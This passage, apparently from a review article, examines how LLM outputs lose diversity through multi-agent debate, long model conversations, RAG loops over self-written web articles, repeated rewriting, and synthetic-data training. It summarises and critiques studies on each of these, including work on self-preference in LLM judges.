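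*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) used one agent from each of the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. On two creative benchmarks, standard debate produced less variety between sessions than voting without debate, so using different models was not enough to prevent the loss. A modified debate procedure restored and increased diversity at similar quality, so the loss also depends on how the models interact.

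### Long conversations between models

Repeated exchanges give models more time to converge. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model converse for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or assigned roles. The copies spoke in random order and saw recent turns along with older ones retrieved from memory. The researchers ran three of these conversations for each of five models.

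The models kept using new words, but their content changed little. The average embedding distance between text from the last 500 rounds and text from the first ten was only 0.192. This distance measures drift rather than variety, since a conversation can cover many subjects and still return to its starting point.

Two other measures capture variety more directly. The Vendi Score for short pieces of text, divided by the number of pieces, fell from 0.716 in the first third of the conversations to 0.696 in the last third. The effective number of topics in each ten-round stretch fell from about 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. The conversations did narrow, but "collapse" is a strong word for such a small drop in the Vendi Score.

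The difference between model and human discussions was much larger. Kong and colleagues gave the opening questions from six Reddit threads to groups of three copies of a model, then compared equal amounts of text from the models and the Reddit users. The Vendi Score, which measures diversity, averaged 0.562 for people and 0.249 for models. More people than models took part in each discussion, but adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the gap only from 0.313 to 0.225. Reddit users also have different experiences and can reply to the opening question without reading every earlier comment.

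The content seems to settle even without conversation partners. A single model that continued from its own text similarly drifted early and then slowed down. For Phi-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna, separate runs with one copy of the model were significantly more alike than runs with three. Adding more copies did not consistently make runs less alike, since runs with five copies of Phi-4 were more alike than runs with three.

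Only one condition mixed different models. GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 held three conversations of 200 rounds together. The table compares how far these conversations had moved from their start by the late stage with same-model groups:

| Group | Distance from the start |
|---|---|
| Three copies of Phi-4 | 0.405 |
| Three copies of GPT-4-mini | 0.346 |
| One of each model | 0.249 |
| Three copies of DeepSeek-V3 | 0.219 |

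The mixed group moved less than the average of the three same-model groups (0.323). Its separate conversations were also 0.086 closer together than those of the same-model groups. This is evidence against the idea that mixing models automatically broadens a conversation, but three conversations is a small sample, and the researchers treat the regression behind the 0.086 figure as exploratory.

The measures may also miss some of the variety in a mixed group, because they combine everything the three models wrote over ten rounds into one vector, which hides differences between the models. Three models with distinct viewpoints could produce varied text in every round while their average barely changed.

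Kong and colleagues tested thirteen kinds of intervention, including higher temperature and periodic unrelated text, but none reliably restored coherent variety. Explicitly telling models to diversify increased the average distance from the start for all four models tested, but no increase was statistically significant. With three conversations per model and condition, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. The instruction may also be harder to follow in a long conversation without a task than in a request for one new slogan.

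Removing GPT-4-mini's long-term memory made separate conversations significantly more alike. The urn example would predict this if the conversations differed partly because of their histories. With less access to its own past, each conversation would depend more on the preferences that all copies of the model share.

### Debates that aim for agreement

For a maths problem, convergence on the right answer is desirable, but independence is also useful. If three models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If two of them copy the first, the vote is right only 70% of the time. Reading one another's answers therefore has to correct enough mistakes to make up for the lost independence.

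*Debate or Vote* (2025) found that a majority vote over independent answers performed about as well as debate among agents. This mostly remained true when the agents had different personas, which changed their prompts but not the underlying models.

Teams of different models have had mixed results. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested two pairings of small models on several tasks. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team was less accurate than the better of the two same-model teams. The table shows the accuracy of debates on GSM-Hard, a set of difficult arithmetic problems:

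| Team | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama and Ministral | 62.0% |
| Qwen only | 58.8% |
| Llama only | 39.3% |
| Qwen and Llama | 33.7% |
| Ministral only | 20.7% |

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Llama and Ministral did far better together than in either same-model team, while Qwen and Llama did worse together than in either. How different two models are does not by itself predict whether they will correct or spread each other's mistakes. Agents also gave in to their peers about as often in mixed teams as in same-model teams. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed teams of three small models beat the best same-model team only occasionally. That is a demanding comparison, since a user may not know in advance which model is best.

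Training can make models agree more. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate each problem for two rounds. They then trained the model, without needing an answer key, to favour reasoning that led to the majority's final answer over reasoning that led to a minority answer.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 32.8% to 59.7% in debates on the MATH benchmark. Its accuracy when answering alone also rose, from 22.9% to 46.0%. The researchers measured self-consistency as

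s = (number of samples that give the most common answer) / (total number of samples)

The largest gain in this measure was 27.6 percentage points, on a set of school maths problems. A higher s means the final answers vary less, and here accuracy was also higher. The copies differed only through random sampling, so these gains did not require different models.

The method works when correct reasoning tends to lead to one answer and mistakes to many. In open-ended writing, an answer's popularity is not evidence that it is correct. If five metaphors about time compared it to a river and one compared it to something else, the same reward would teach the model to choose the river.

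## Outputs that come back as sources or drafts

A model's answer can also become a source for later answers if someone publishes it on the web. Someone might ask a chatbot for the best laptops, turn the reply into an article and publish it. When another person asks the same question, their chatbot may find the article and answer from it. The second chatbot is using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for documents and adds them to the context before the model answers.

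Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated what happens when a model keeps answering from articles based on its own answers. They used 1,019 entity and editorial questions. Entity questions ask for a comparison of named things, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" Editorial questions are more general, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because their answers should agree anyway. The starting documents were web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for these questions.

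### How the loop works

In each round, a model reads the documents and answers the question ten times at temperature 1. The researchers remove the citations from one or more of the answers, and the model expands each of these into an article without changing its substance. The articles then join or replace the documents for the next round:

| Simulation | Change to the documents in each round | Rounds |
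|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every document | 10 |
| Replace One | One new article replaces one original document | 20 |
| Search | One new article joins a pool that keeps all the originals, and a search picks the ten most relevant passages | 30 |

All ten answers in a round are generated from the same documents, so comparing them measures within-run diversity. For entity questions, Druck and Smith call a round collapsed if all ten answers name exactly the same entities. For editorial questions, GPT-5.2 compares ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers, and the round counts as collapsed if it labels all ten pairs as paraphrases.

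The researchers also ran a control without any self-written articles. The answers did not collapse and varied only as much as expected from random sampling. Asking the same question round after round is therefore not enough to cause the narrowing.

### How often the answers collapsed

By the final round, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (79.6%) had collapsed. The rates in the first round, before any self-written article entered, imply that about 126 (8%) had started that way. The table shows the share of questions with collapsed answers:

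| Simulation and model | Entity, start | Entity, end | Editorial, start | Editorial, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 80% | 7% | 69% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 92% | 11% | 98% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 74% | 8% | 83% |

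The last row covers 844 simulations, more than half of the total. Search is also the most realistic of the three designs, because the articles compete with the original pages for a place in the context.

Replacing a single article was enough to start the process, with 22.8% of entity questions collapsed afterward, compared with 28.7% when every document was replaced at once. For editorial questions, the figures were 50.9% and 64.9%, though many of those questions had been collapsed from the start.

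Under the definition for entity questions, long answers are less likely to count as collapsed. Suppose each name on a list appears in any given answer with probability 0.98. Ten answers then name exactly the same entities about 36% of the time if the list has five names, but only 5% of the time if it has fifteen. Druck and Smith found that questions whose first answers named more entities collapsed less often (a correlation of −0.34) and concluded that initial variety offers some protection, but part of that correlation may come from the definition.

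Chance alone would narrow the answers, but more slowly. Suppose half of ten documents mention a streamer, and each new answer mentions the streamer with a probability equal to that share. The ten answers might split six to four, and if they become the next ten documents, the following round starts from 60%. On average, the probability that two answers disagree about the streamer falls by a tenth with each full replacement:

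D after t replacements = 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ

After nine replacements, as in Replace All, D is still 0.19. The simulated answers narrowed faster because the models did not reproduce the proportions in their documents. A typical entity appeared in more answers than documents, and one found in about five of the ten documents was mentioned about as often as one found in all ten. In the urn model, this kind of more-than-proportional reinforcement eventually leaves only one answer.

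### Different survivors in separate runs

In the first round of the Twitch example, GPT-5.2 named Kai Cenat in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was now in all ten, while Ninja, a frequent choice at first, had disappeared. The answers stayed this uniform for the rest of the simulation.

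Druck and Smith ran the simulation nine times for this question, and different streamers remained at the end each time. The answers within each run had become almost identical, but they still differed somewhat between runs, so taking one final answer from each run would give several different lists of names.

The researchers did not measure how varied such a pool would be compared with nine answers from the first round. The models amplify names that are already common, whereas chance alone would roughly preserve the pool's original proportions, as in the urn model. Across questions, entities that appeared in all the first answers dropped out only about 7–10% of the time, while rare ones dropped out very often. The final lists from separate runs therefore probably share a core of famous names and differ in the others.

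Variety between runs may not help ordinary users much. People who search the same web share one history, which amounts to a single run. A chatbot might have converged on a different list if other articles had appeared first, but its users would never see it.

### Whether a model favours its own articles

Druck and Smith examined citations to learn why a single article had so much influence. In the second round of Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat could cite one article it had written itself or the remaining original documents. The citation rate was 38.9% for self-written articles, 9.4% for original pages that a detector classified as AI-generated, and 7.4% for human-written pages. Being AI-generated therefore gave a page little advantage by itself.

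Self-written articles were cited more often than original documents even after the researchers accounted for quality. GPT-5.2 scored every document from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The self-written articles scored 1.23 points higher for giving a direct answer and 0.78 higher for relevance, but no higher for accuracy. Among documents with full marks for directness, relevance and organisation, the citation rates were 38.2% for the 75 self-written articles and 13.3% for the 118 original documents. In a regression that included all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate, and AI authorship of an original page added nothing.

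Druck and Smith suggest that the remaining gap comes from self-bias, a model's preference for its own answer in its own style. But the articles differ from the original pages in more than authorship. Each article answers the exact question and condenses what the model found in all the other documents, so it probably agrees with most of them. The original pages had other purposes, and a score for directness may not capture the whole difference.

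A fair test would need another model's article made in the same way. For example, Gemini could answer the question from the same documents and expand its answer under the same instructions. GPT could then choose between the two articles. *RAG Collapse* has no such condition. Druck and Smith leave it to future work, so their 26 points combine the effect of who wrote the article with the effect of how it was made.

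### Evidence from models that judge text

The idea of self-bias comes from research that uses language models as judges. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 choose between summaries of news articles. Each model favoured its own summaries over those by people and other models. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in proportion to that ability.

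A judge may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this explains much of capable models' self-preference, though they still showed harmful self-preference when their own answers were wrong.

Even that part has another possible cause. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and may pick its own wrong answer by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore measured

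excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

In both cases, the alternative is the same better answer. With this comparison, measured self-preference fell by an average of 89.6% across reproductions of four earlier studies. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Qwen2.5 7B picked its own inferior answer 37.6% of the time, but this was only 4.9 points above the comparison rate. Gemma 2 9B picked its own inferior answer 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points above the comparison rate, so some models may have a real preference for their own answers. *RAG Collapse* lacks this kind of matched comparison, and adding one might also shrink its 26-point figure.

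In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference without differences in writing style. Ten models each picked 20 story elements, such as an event or a character trait, from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. They then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Two of the models gave nearly everything the same scores. Excluding those two, and after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the models favored their own selections by 0.003 points.

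Labels had a much clearer effect. The researchers told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and this was sometimes false:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average rating by about 0.4 points, and the true author made almost no difference. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect on one of their two news datasets, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own. On the other dataset, swapping the labels had no clear effect.

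In *RAG Collapse*, the documents appeared in the context only as numbered texts with titles, so any preference must have come from their content or style, not from a label. Rating a text highly is different from copying it, so these studies can suggest a cause for the narrowing but do not measure it.

### How the article was made

Studies of retrieval suggest that whether a model favors its own text depends heavily on how that text was made. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 two passages containing the same correct answer and asked which one they had relied on. When the model-written passages were paraphrases of human ones, neither model consistently favored its own text.

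The result changed when models wrote the passages directly from the question and its answer. GPT-3.5 relied on these passages 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on the other, while Llama 2 did so 38% and 57% of the time. This test used only 100 passages, but they resemble Druck and Smith's articles, which also start from a question and an answer.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, made articles from sources instead of answers. For each of 1,000 search queries, they started with ten web pages and added one AI-written article per round for 20 rounds. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote each article by combining a random selection of the pages, and the same model later answered the queries. The table shows the results with BM25, a standard search method based on matching words:

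| Articles added | Share of the pool | Share of the top ten results | Share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 68% |

The search favoured the articles, and their share of the model's citations was even higher than their share of the search results. Accuracy stayed the same, so checking only whether the answers were correct would not have revealed that most of the sources had changed. The researchers did not measure how varied the answers were.

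In a second version, the articles contained plausible false facts and did not draw on the original pages. After 20 rounds, these articles made up 19% of the top ten results but only 0.5% of citations. GPT-5-nano wrote the articles in both versions, so its own authorship was not enough to make it cite a text, and the article's content mattered far more.

In an earlier simulation for *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) repeatedly added five models' answers to a collection of human-written documents. Model-written text consistently ranked above human text in searches. Between the first round with model text and the last, the share of questions with a correct answer among the top five results fell by about 20% on two datasets, but the accuracy of the models' own answers held steady. The five models' texts were mixed, so this experiment cannot separate a model's response to its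 own text from its response to others'. Wang and Pang's network of models with a shared database also shows that outputs can converge when models read more than their own text.

### How far the simulations resemble the web

Druck and Smith add no new human text to their loop because, they say, simulating new publications would have required too many extra assumptions. Search keeps the original documents, but in Replace All and Replace One they eventually disappear, so a lost name can return only if the model can reproduce it from training.

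New text from outside the loop could make a large difference. In the streamer example, suppose that in each round an average of one document in ten comes from outside, and that half of these mention the streamer. The probability that two answers disagree would then settle at about 0.32 instead of falling towards zero. Real models amplify common names, so they might still collapse, and the simulations cannot show how much outside text would prevent it.

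It is also unclear how often models retrieve their own answers. Druck and Smith's detector classified 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. An audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos put the share at about 16% across four search engines, according to *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026). Differences in the questions, search engines and detection methods may explain the gap. These figures don't show which model wrote the pages, or whether the pages were based on a model's answer to the same question.

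Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which has an interest in the subject. *AI Search Collapse*, the company's version of the paper, describes Graphite as a growth agency and Smith, its chief executive, as a teacher of search engine optimisation and the equivalent for AI answers. Marketers most want to influence the answers to entity questions. But the researchers published their raw data and rejected several settings that made collapse faster, including short answers, larger passages and the use of raw answers as sources.

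The instructions may matter as much as the documents. Druck and Smith told the models to use the context to answer thoroughly, but did not ask for anything new. When Ibrahim and colleagues showed models an earlier answer and asked for a new one, variety rose. Druck and Smith did not test prompts designed to prevent collapse, so it is unclear whether asking for less common choices would have kept Ninja or Squeezie on the list.

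### Drafts rewritten again and again

An earlier output can also come back as a draft. If someone asks a model to rephrase a sentence, then asks it to rephrase the result, each output becomes the whole of the next input apart from the instruction. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, treat this as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one:

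P(next sentence | all earlier sentences) = P(next sentence | current sentence)

The model's weights stay fixed, unlike in collapse through retraining. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that the model rewrites sentence i as sentence j. If X₀ lists the probabilities of the possible starting sentences, the probabilities after n rewrites are

Xₙ = X₀Pⁿ

If the number of possible sentences is finite, every chain eventually enters a group of sentences that it cannot leave. If the group has only one sentence, the text stops changing. If it has two, the text may alternate between them forever. If the group is large, the wording can keep changing for a long time.

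Rewriting can raise or lower variety, depending on the starting texts. Suppose a model rewrites any sentence as A 90% of the time and as B 10% of the time. If all the drafts start as A, one rewrite raises their entropy from 0 to 0.47 bits. If half start as A and half as B, the same rewrite lowers it from 1 bit to 0.47.

Geng and colleagues also prove that applying the same rewriting process to two sets of drafts cannot make the sets easier to tell apart. They measure the difference between the sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when their probabilities are identical. Rewriting can only reduce this number or leave it unchanged. Random rewording may therefore add variety without adding information about which draft a text came from.

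### When rewriting settles and when it keeps going

To test this in practice, the researchers took 450 opening sentences from book summaries, film scripts and news articles. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, rephrased each sentence 50 times in a row. The models always chose the most likely token in one version of the test and sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9 in the other.

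Without random sampling, most chains soon settled into one sentence or a short cycle. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "begin" and "start". Llama alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". Sampling produced many more distinct sentences on average, but in the published example Qwen still used only the same two versions of the prologue sentence.

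Llama's sampled chain turned the same five words into a 36-word sentence about background information, a solid foundation and events that unfold coherently. The original sentence contained none of those details, although Llama was told to preserve its meaning. Geng and colleagues count every change of wording as a new sentence, so padding like this counts as variety.

In a longer test, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each sentence 500 times with sampling:

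| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sentences after 50 rewrites | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Distinct sentences after 500 rewrites | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Chains with at most 3 distinct sentences in the last 50 rewrites | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Chains with a never-before-seen sentence in the last 50 rewrites | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |

New sentences became rarer but did not stop. For scripts and book summaries, about half of the first 50 rewrites were new, and about one in six after that. A typical chain kept returning to around ten or eleven common sentences and occasionally produced others.

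The wording of the instruction mattered less than sampling. Two versions of the request to rephrase produced similar numbers of distinct sentences. Alternating between instructions produced more distinct sentences, though some still repeated. Sentences also repeated when GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash took turns rephrasing the draft.

Longer texts leave more room for change. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote whole paragraphs, the full text seldom repeated exactly, but single sentences often did. "Hooray for best friends!" appeared in all 50 versions of one paragraph. When models rewrote single sentences, longer ones usually led to more distinct versions. This correlation was clearest for GPT-4o-mini on book summaries (0.64) and almost absent for some other models on film scripts.

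Translation into another language and back creates a similar chain. GPT-4o-mini repeatedly translated a sentence in which Elizabeth "reads through Darcy's letter" into French and back to English. The first round trip changed "reads" to the past tense "read", and the present tense did not return in any of the 19 rounds shown. "Mixture" became "mix" but later came back. Each round translates only the previous output, so a lost detail can return only by chance. Google Translate, which gives nearly the same output each time for the same input, produced far fewer distinct sentences than GPT-4o-mini.

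These counts measure variety along a single chain, and Geng and colleagues did not compare them with independent sampling. Without random sampling, 50 separate requests to rephrase the original sentence would give practically the same answer, so even a cycle of two sentences is more varied. With random sampling, they might produce more or fewer versions than a chain of 50. The researchers also did not report how much chains that start from the same sentence differ from one another.

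Outputs can also become more alike in qualities such as tone while their exact wording keeps changing. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models and tracked their toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They found that texts tended to drift towards particular values, called attractors. Where a text ended up depended on the starting text, the instructions and the model, and the drift was stronger for toxicity than for length.

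## Generating and training on synthetic data

When developers use a model to write thousands of training examples, they can leave earlier outputs out of the prompt, include them as examples to imitate, or list them as ideas to avoid. This choice affects how varied the dataset is, and a model trained on the dataset may inherit any lack of variety.

### Examples to imitate

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential pipeline, included some of the model's earlier outputs as examples in its prompts. It started with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. GPT-3 then wrote new tasks after being shown eight examples, six written by people and two it had written earlier. A new task joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing task was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures overlap from 0 to 1, based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the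 same order. The pipeline produced about 52,000 instructions.

Humans wrote most of the examples in each prompt, which limited how far the examples could drift towards the model's typical output. Each call also drew a new selection from the pool, so the examples varied between calls. But the filter compared only words, so two tasks with the same idea could both pass if their wording differed enough.

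Developers still show models examples, but even when the examples are real, the output may not be as varied as real data. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) generated maths tutoring sessions with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one approach, the language model saw real sessions and wrote whole new ones. In another, a small network planned the sequence of moves, such as a hint from the tutor or a question from the student, and the language model then put the plan into words.

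The researchers measured how much the order of moves differed from the order in real sessions, with 0 meaning no difference. Two sets of real sessions differed by 0.063. The best version with examples scored about 0.37, and the planned sessions scored 0.145. A planner that learned to maximise its reward, instead of sampling plans in proportion to it, scored 0.267. The comparison favours the planners because the researchers scored their plans and did not test whether the finished text followed them.

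The type of model also matters. For *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025), the researchers compared Llama 3.1 70B before assistant training (the base model) and after it. Each prompt included three real examples. The table shows the average embedding similarity between generated items:

| Data | Base model | Assistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.162 | 0.256 |
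| School maths problems | 0.313 | 0.421 |
| Coding questions | 0.468 | 0.389 |

The base model wrote more varied text in three of the four cases. On coding questions, it repeated phrases from the examples, which made its outputs more alike.

Zhu and colleagues also tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o for maths problems. Independent sampling gave a similarity of 0.427. Showing the model its previous problems and asking for a distinct one lowered this only to 0.398, a much smaller change than Ibrahim and colleagues found when they showed a single earlier answer. The growing list of problems may have been too long to help. Asking for several problems in one reply gave 0.347, and using personas gave 0.308, although the personas mostly changed the problems' background details.

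BARE combines the two kinds of model. The base model writes a rough example, and an assistant model then improves it while keeping its concept. The second step is a form of peer-conditioning, with a different draft in every call. To test the results, the researchers trained a small Llama model on 1,000 generated maths problems and gave it 500 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

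| Source of the training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama assistant model | 17.8% |
| Llama base model | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Llama base model, improved by the Llama assistant | 29.8% |
| Llama base model, improved by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

Variety is probably not the only reason for the gains, because the assistant models also corrected mistakes in the drafts.

### A list of ideas to avoid

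*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, April 2026) describes a pipeline that shows the model earlier ideas so that it can avoid them. Lingo and Chhajer used GPT-5 mini to generate packaging concepts, exam questions in biology and computer science, and creative writing prompts. Each run had 200 batches of five ideas.

In the baseline runs, each batch came from a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers measured the share of ideas from the last 50 batches that had an embedding similarity above 0.85 with at least one idea from the first 50 batches. It was 34% for exam questions, 8.4% for writing prompts and 4% for packaging, with one run for each.

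Lingo and Chhajer call this a progressive loss of diversity, but the model and prompt are the same for every batch, so batch 200 is no more repetitive in itself than batch 1. New ideas match earlier ones more often only because there are more earlier ones to match. Each late idea had about 250 early ideas to match. If every pair matches with probability r, independently of the others, then

1 − (1 − r)²⁵⁰ = 0.34

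which gives an r of about 0.0017, or one pair in 600. With 1,000 earlier ideas instead of 250, up to 81% of new exam questions would repeat one of them. A small sample can therefore look varied even if a large dataset from the same prompt would consist mostly of repeats.

Dynamic Context Evolution stores every accepted idea in a database and writes a new prompt for each batch. The prompt lists the ten most recent ideas, five ideas from the most crowded regions of embedding space, and the number of ideas in each category. It also contains one of four rotating instructions: fill the emptiest categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from unrelated industries, or obey an extreme constraint. The first 40% of batches explore broadly, and the rest concentrate on gaps.

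Each new idea must pass two filters. In the first, the model estimates how likely another model would be to propose the same idea, and the software discards any idea that scores 0.10 or more. The second filter discards any idea whose similarity to a stored idea is above 0.85.

The first filter seems to have removed almost nothing. In a packaging run with both filters but a fixed prompt, the pipeline kept 943 of 1,000 ideas and rejected the other 57 as duplicates. The prompt set a target of scores below 0.10, so the model may just have given its ideas low scores. In the baseline, which had no such target, 852 of 1,000 ideas scored 0.10 or more. The scores also barely correlated with how typical an idea was (−0.065).

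The request for unusual ideas may have increased repetition. The duplicate filter rejected 57 ideas when the prompt asked for unusual ones, but would have rejected only 30 of the 1,000 baseline ideas. This difference could be chance, since each condition was run only once, but it resembles Parikh's finding that models asked for an unusual fruit often choose the same one.

### What each part contributes

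Lingo and Chhajer tested different combinations of the parts on packaging ideas. The table shows the average share of late ideas that repeated early ones, and the number of groups that a clustering algorithm found among all the ideas in one run:

| Version | Runs | Repeats | Groups, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory or filters | 3 | 5.6% | 2 |
| Obviousness filter | 2 | 3.2% | 14 |
| Obviousness and duplicate filters | 3 | 0% | 2 |
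| Duplicate filter | 1 | 0% | 9 |
| Changing prompt | 1 | 2.8% | 17 |
| Changing prompt and duplicate filter | 1 | 0% | 19 |
| All three | 3 | 0% | 18 |

Every version with the duplicate filter had a repeat rate of zero, including the version with only the filter. This is partly by construction, because the filter removes ideas with a similarity above 0.85 and the measure counts those same ideas as repeats. The rate was still zero when the researchers measured it with a different encoder, but with that encoder only 0.8% of the late baseline ideas counted as repeats, so there was little for the filter to remove.

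The number of groups does not follow from the filter in this way, but it varied widely across the three baseline runs (2, 14 and 17), so the 9 groups from the single run with only the duplicate filter could be ordinary variation. The full pipeline consistently produced 17 or 18 groups. When the researchers lowered the minimum group size from five ideas to three, the baseline averaged more groups than the full pipeline (32.7 compared with 19.7).

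The number of ideas that the duplicate filter rejects is more informative, because it shows how often the model still repeats itself. The next table compares a fixed prompt with the changing one, with both filters in use each time:

| Task and model | Rejected, fixed prompt | Rejected, changing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging, GPT-5 mini | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Writing prompts, GPT-5 mini | 5.3% | 2.8% |
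| Exam questions, GPT-5 mini | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| Packaging, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.1% | 11.0% |

The changing prompt helped most where the model repeated itself most. For GPT-5 mini's packaging ideas, generating a few more ideas independently and deleting the duplicates would have worked about as well. For Claude Haiku, the changing prompt prevented almost two-thirds of the repeats.

The experiment cannot show how much of this benefit came from listing earlier ideas, because the category counts and rotating instructions changed along with the list. The acceptance rate was 98.0% in batches with extreme constraints and lowest, at 90.8%, in batches with the instruction to fill empty categories. The model made up its own category names and used 707 of them for 950 ideas, so nearly every category looked empty.

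A varied dataset also has to be large enough to be useful. The researchers trained classifiers to predict an idea's category from its text. For exam questions, the full pipeline left 54 training examples in the largest categories, and the classifier scored 12.7% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missed labels. The baseline had 355 examples and scored 83.8%. Raising the duplicate threshold to 0.90, which allows questions to be more alike, left 164 examples and raised the score to 44.9%.

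The pipeline had kept 919 of 1,000 questions, so the filter was not the main cause of this shortage. The researchers left out categories with fewer than ten examples, and the more varied questions were spread over many small categories. They also tested each classifier on a fifth of its own dataset, so the test for the repetitive baseline could include near-copies of its training questions, which would make it easier. A shared test set of questions written by people would be fairer.

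### From narrow data to a narrow model

Training data can affect the variety of a model's outputs even in a single round of training. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 through post-training and found that the same training method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. Versions trained on a narrow set of worked reasoning examples lost more variety in the first stage, while ordinary assistant versions lost more in a later stage, when they learned from preferences between answers.

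If each new model trains on the previous model's outputs, the losses of diversity can add up to model collapse. Druck and Smith illustrate this with a die. Someone rolls it ten times and then reweights it to match the results. If no roll is a 2, the new die can never land on 2. The chance that a particular number is missing from ten rolls is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%.

Rare ideas disappear from large datasets in the same way. Suppose an idea appears once in 1,000 examples, and a model that has learned the proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new ones. On average, one of these will contain the idea, but there is a 37% chance that none will. If the next model learns only from the new examples, the loss is permanent. The chance that the idea has disappeared after t rounds is approximately

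qₜ = exp(qₜ₋₁ − 1), starting from q₀ = 0

This gives a rare idea a 73% chance of being lost after five rounds and an 84% chance after ten. The rare ideas that survive become more common on average, so variety falls even though no idea is at a disadvantage.

In a training loop with no real data, only one output eventually remains. Xie and Hu (2026) report in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that each output's chance of being the one left equals its original share. Many separate loops, taken together, would therefore preserve the original mix, as the urns do, but models that train on the same web are in effect part of a single loop.

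Sampling settings can speed up the loss of diversity. Xie and Hu point out that low temperatures and strict top-p limits remove rare outputs before they can enter the next training set. At a temperature of 0.8, each round raises the odds between two options to the power 1.25 (1/0.8). If one option starts at 60% and the other at 40%, the first reaches 98% after ten rounds, even if every model learns its training data perfectly.

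### Replacing, keeping and adding data

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, tested such loops over 50 generations at a temperature of 0.8. In every generation, they trained a new model with about 10 million parameters and had it write 10,000 logic expressions, such as "not (True and False)". They measured variety by the average number of changes needed to turn one expression into another, adjusted for length:

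| Training data for each generation | Variety lost after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's outputs | 100%, by generation 39 |
| The last dataset, with a tenth replaced by new outputs | 68% |
| Equal parts of the original data and each earlier generation's outputs | 30% |
| All earlier data plus a new batch, 10% of it fresh real data | 22% |

In the growing dataset, variety fell by 36% without fresh data and by 11% when a quarter of each new batch was real. The researchers expect all versions to lose all their variety eventually, but they ran most versions only once, and the trend over 50 generations does not show whether they will.

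The outputs also became more accurate as they narrowed. All the original expressions were true, but about a fifth of those the first model generated were not. In the loop without real data, every expression was true by generation six.

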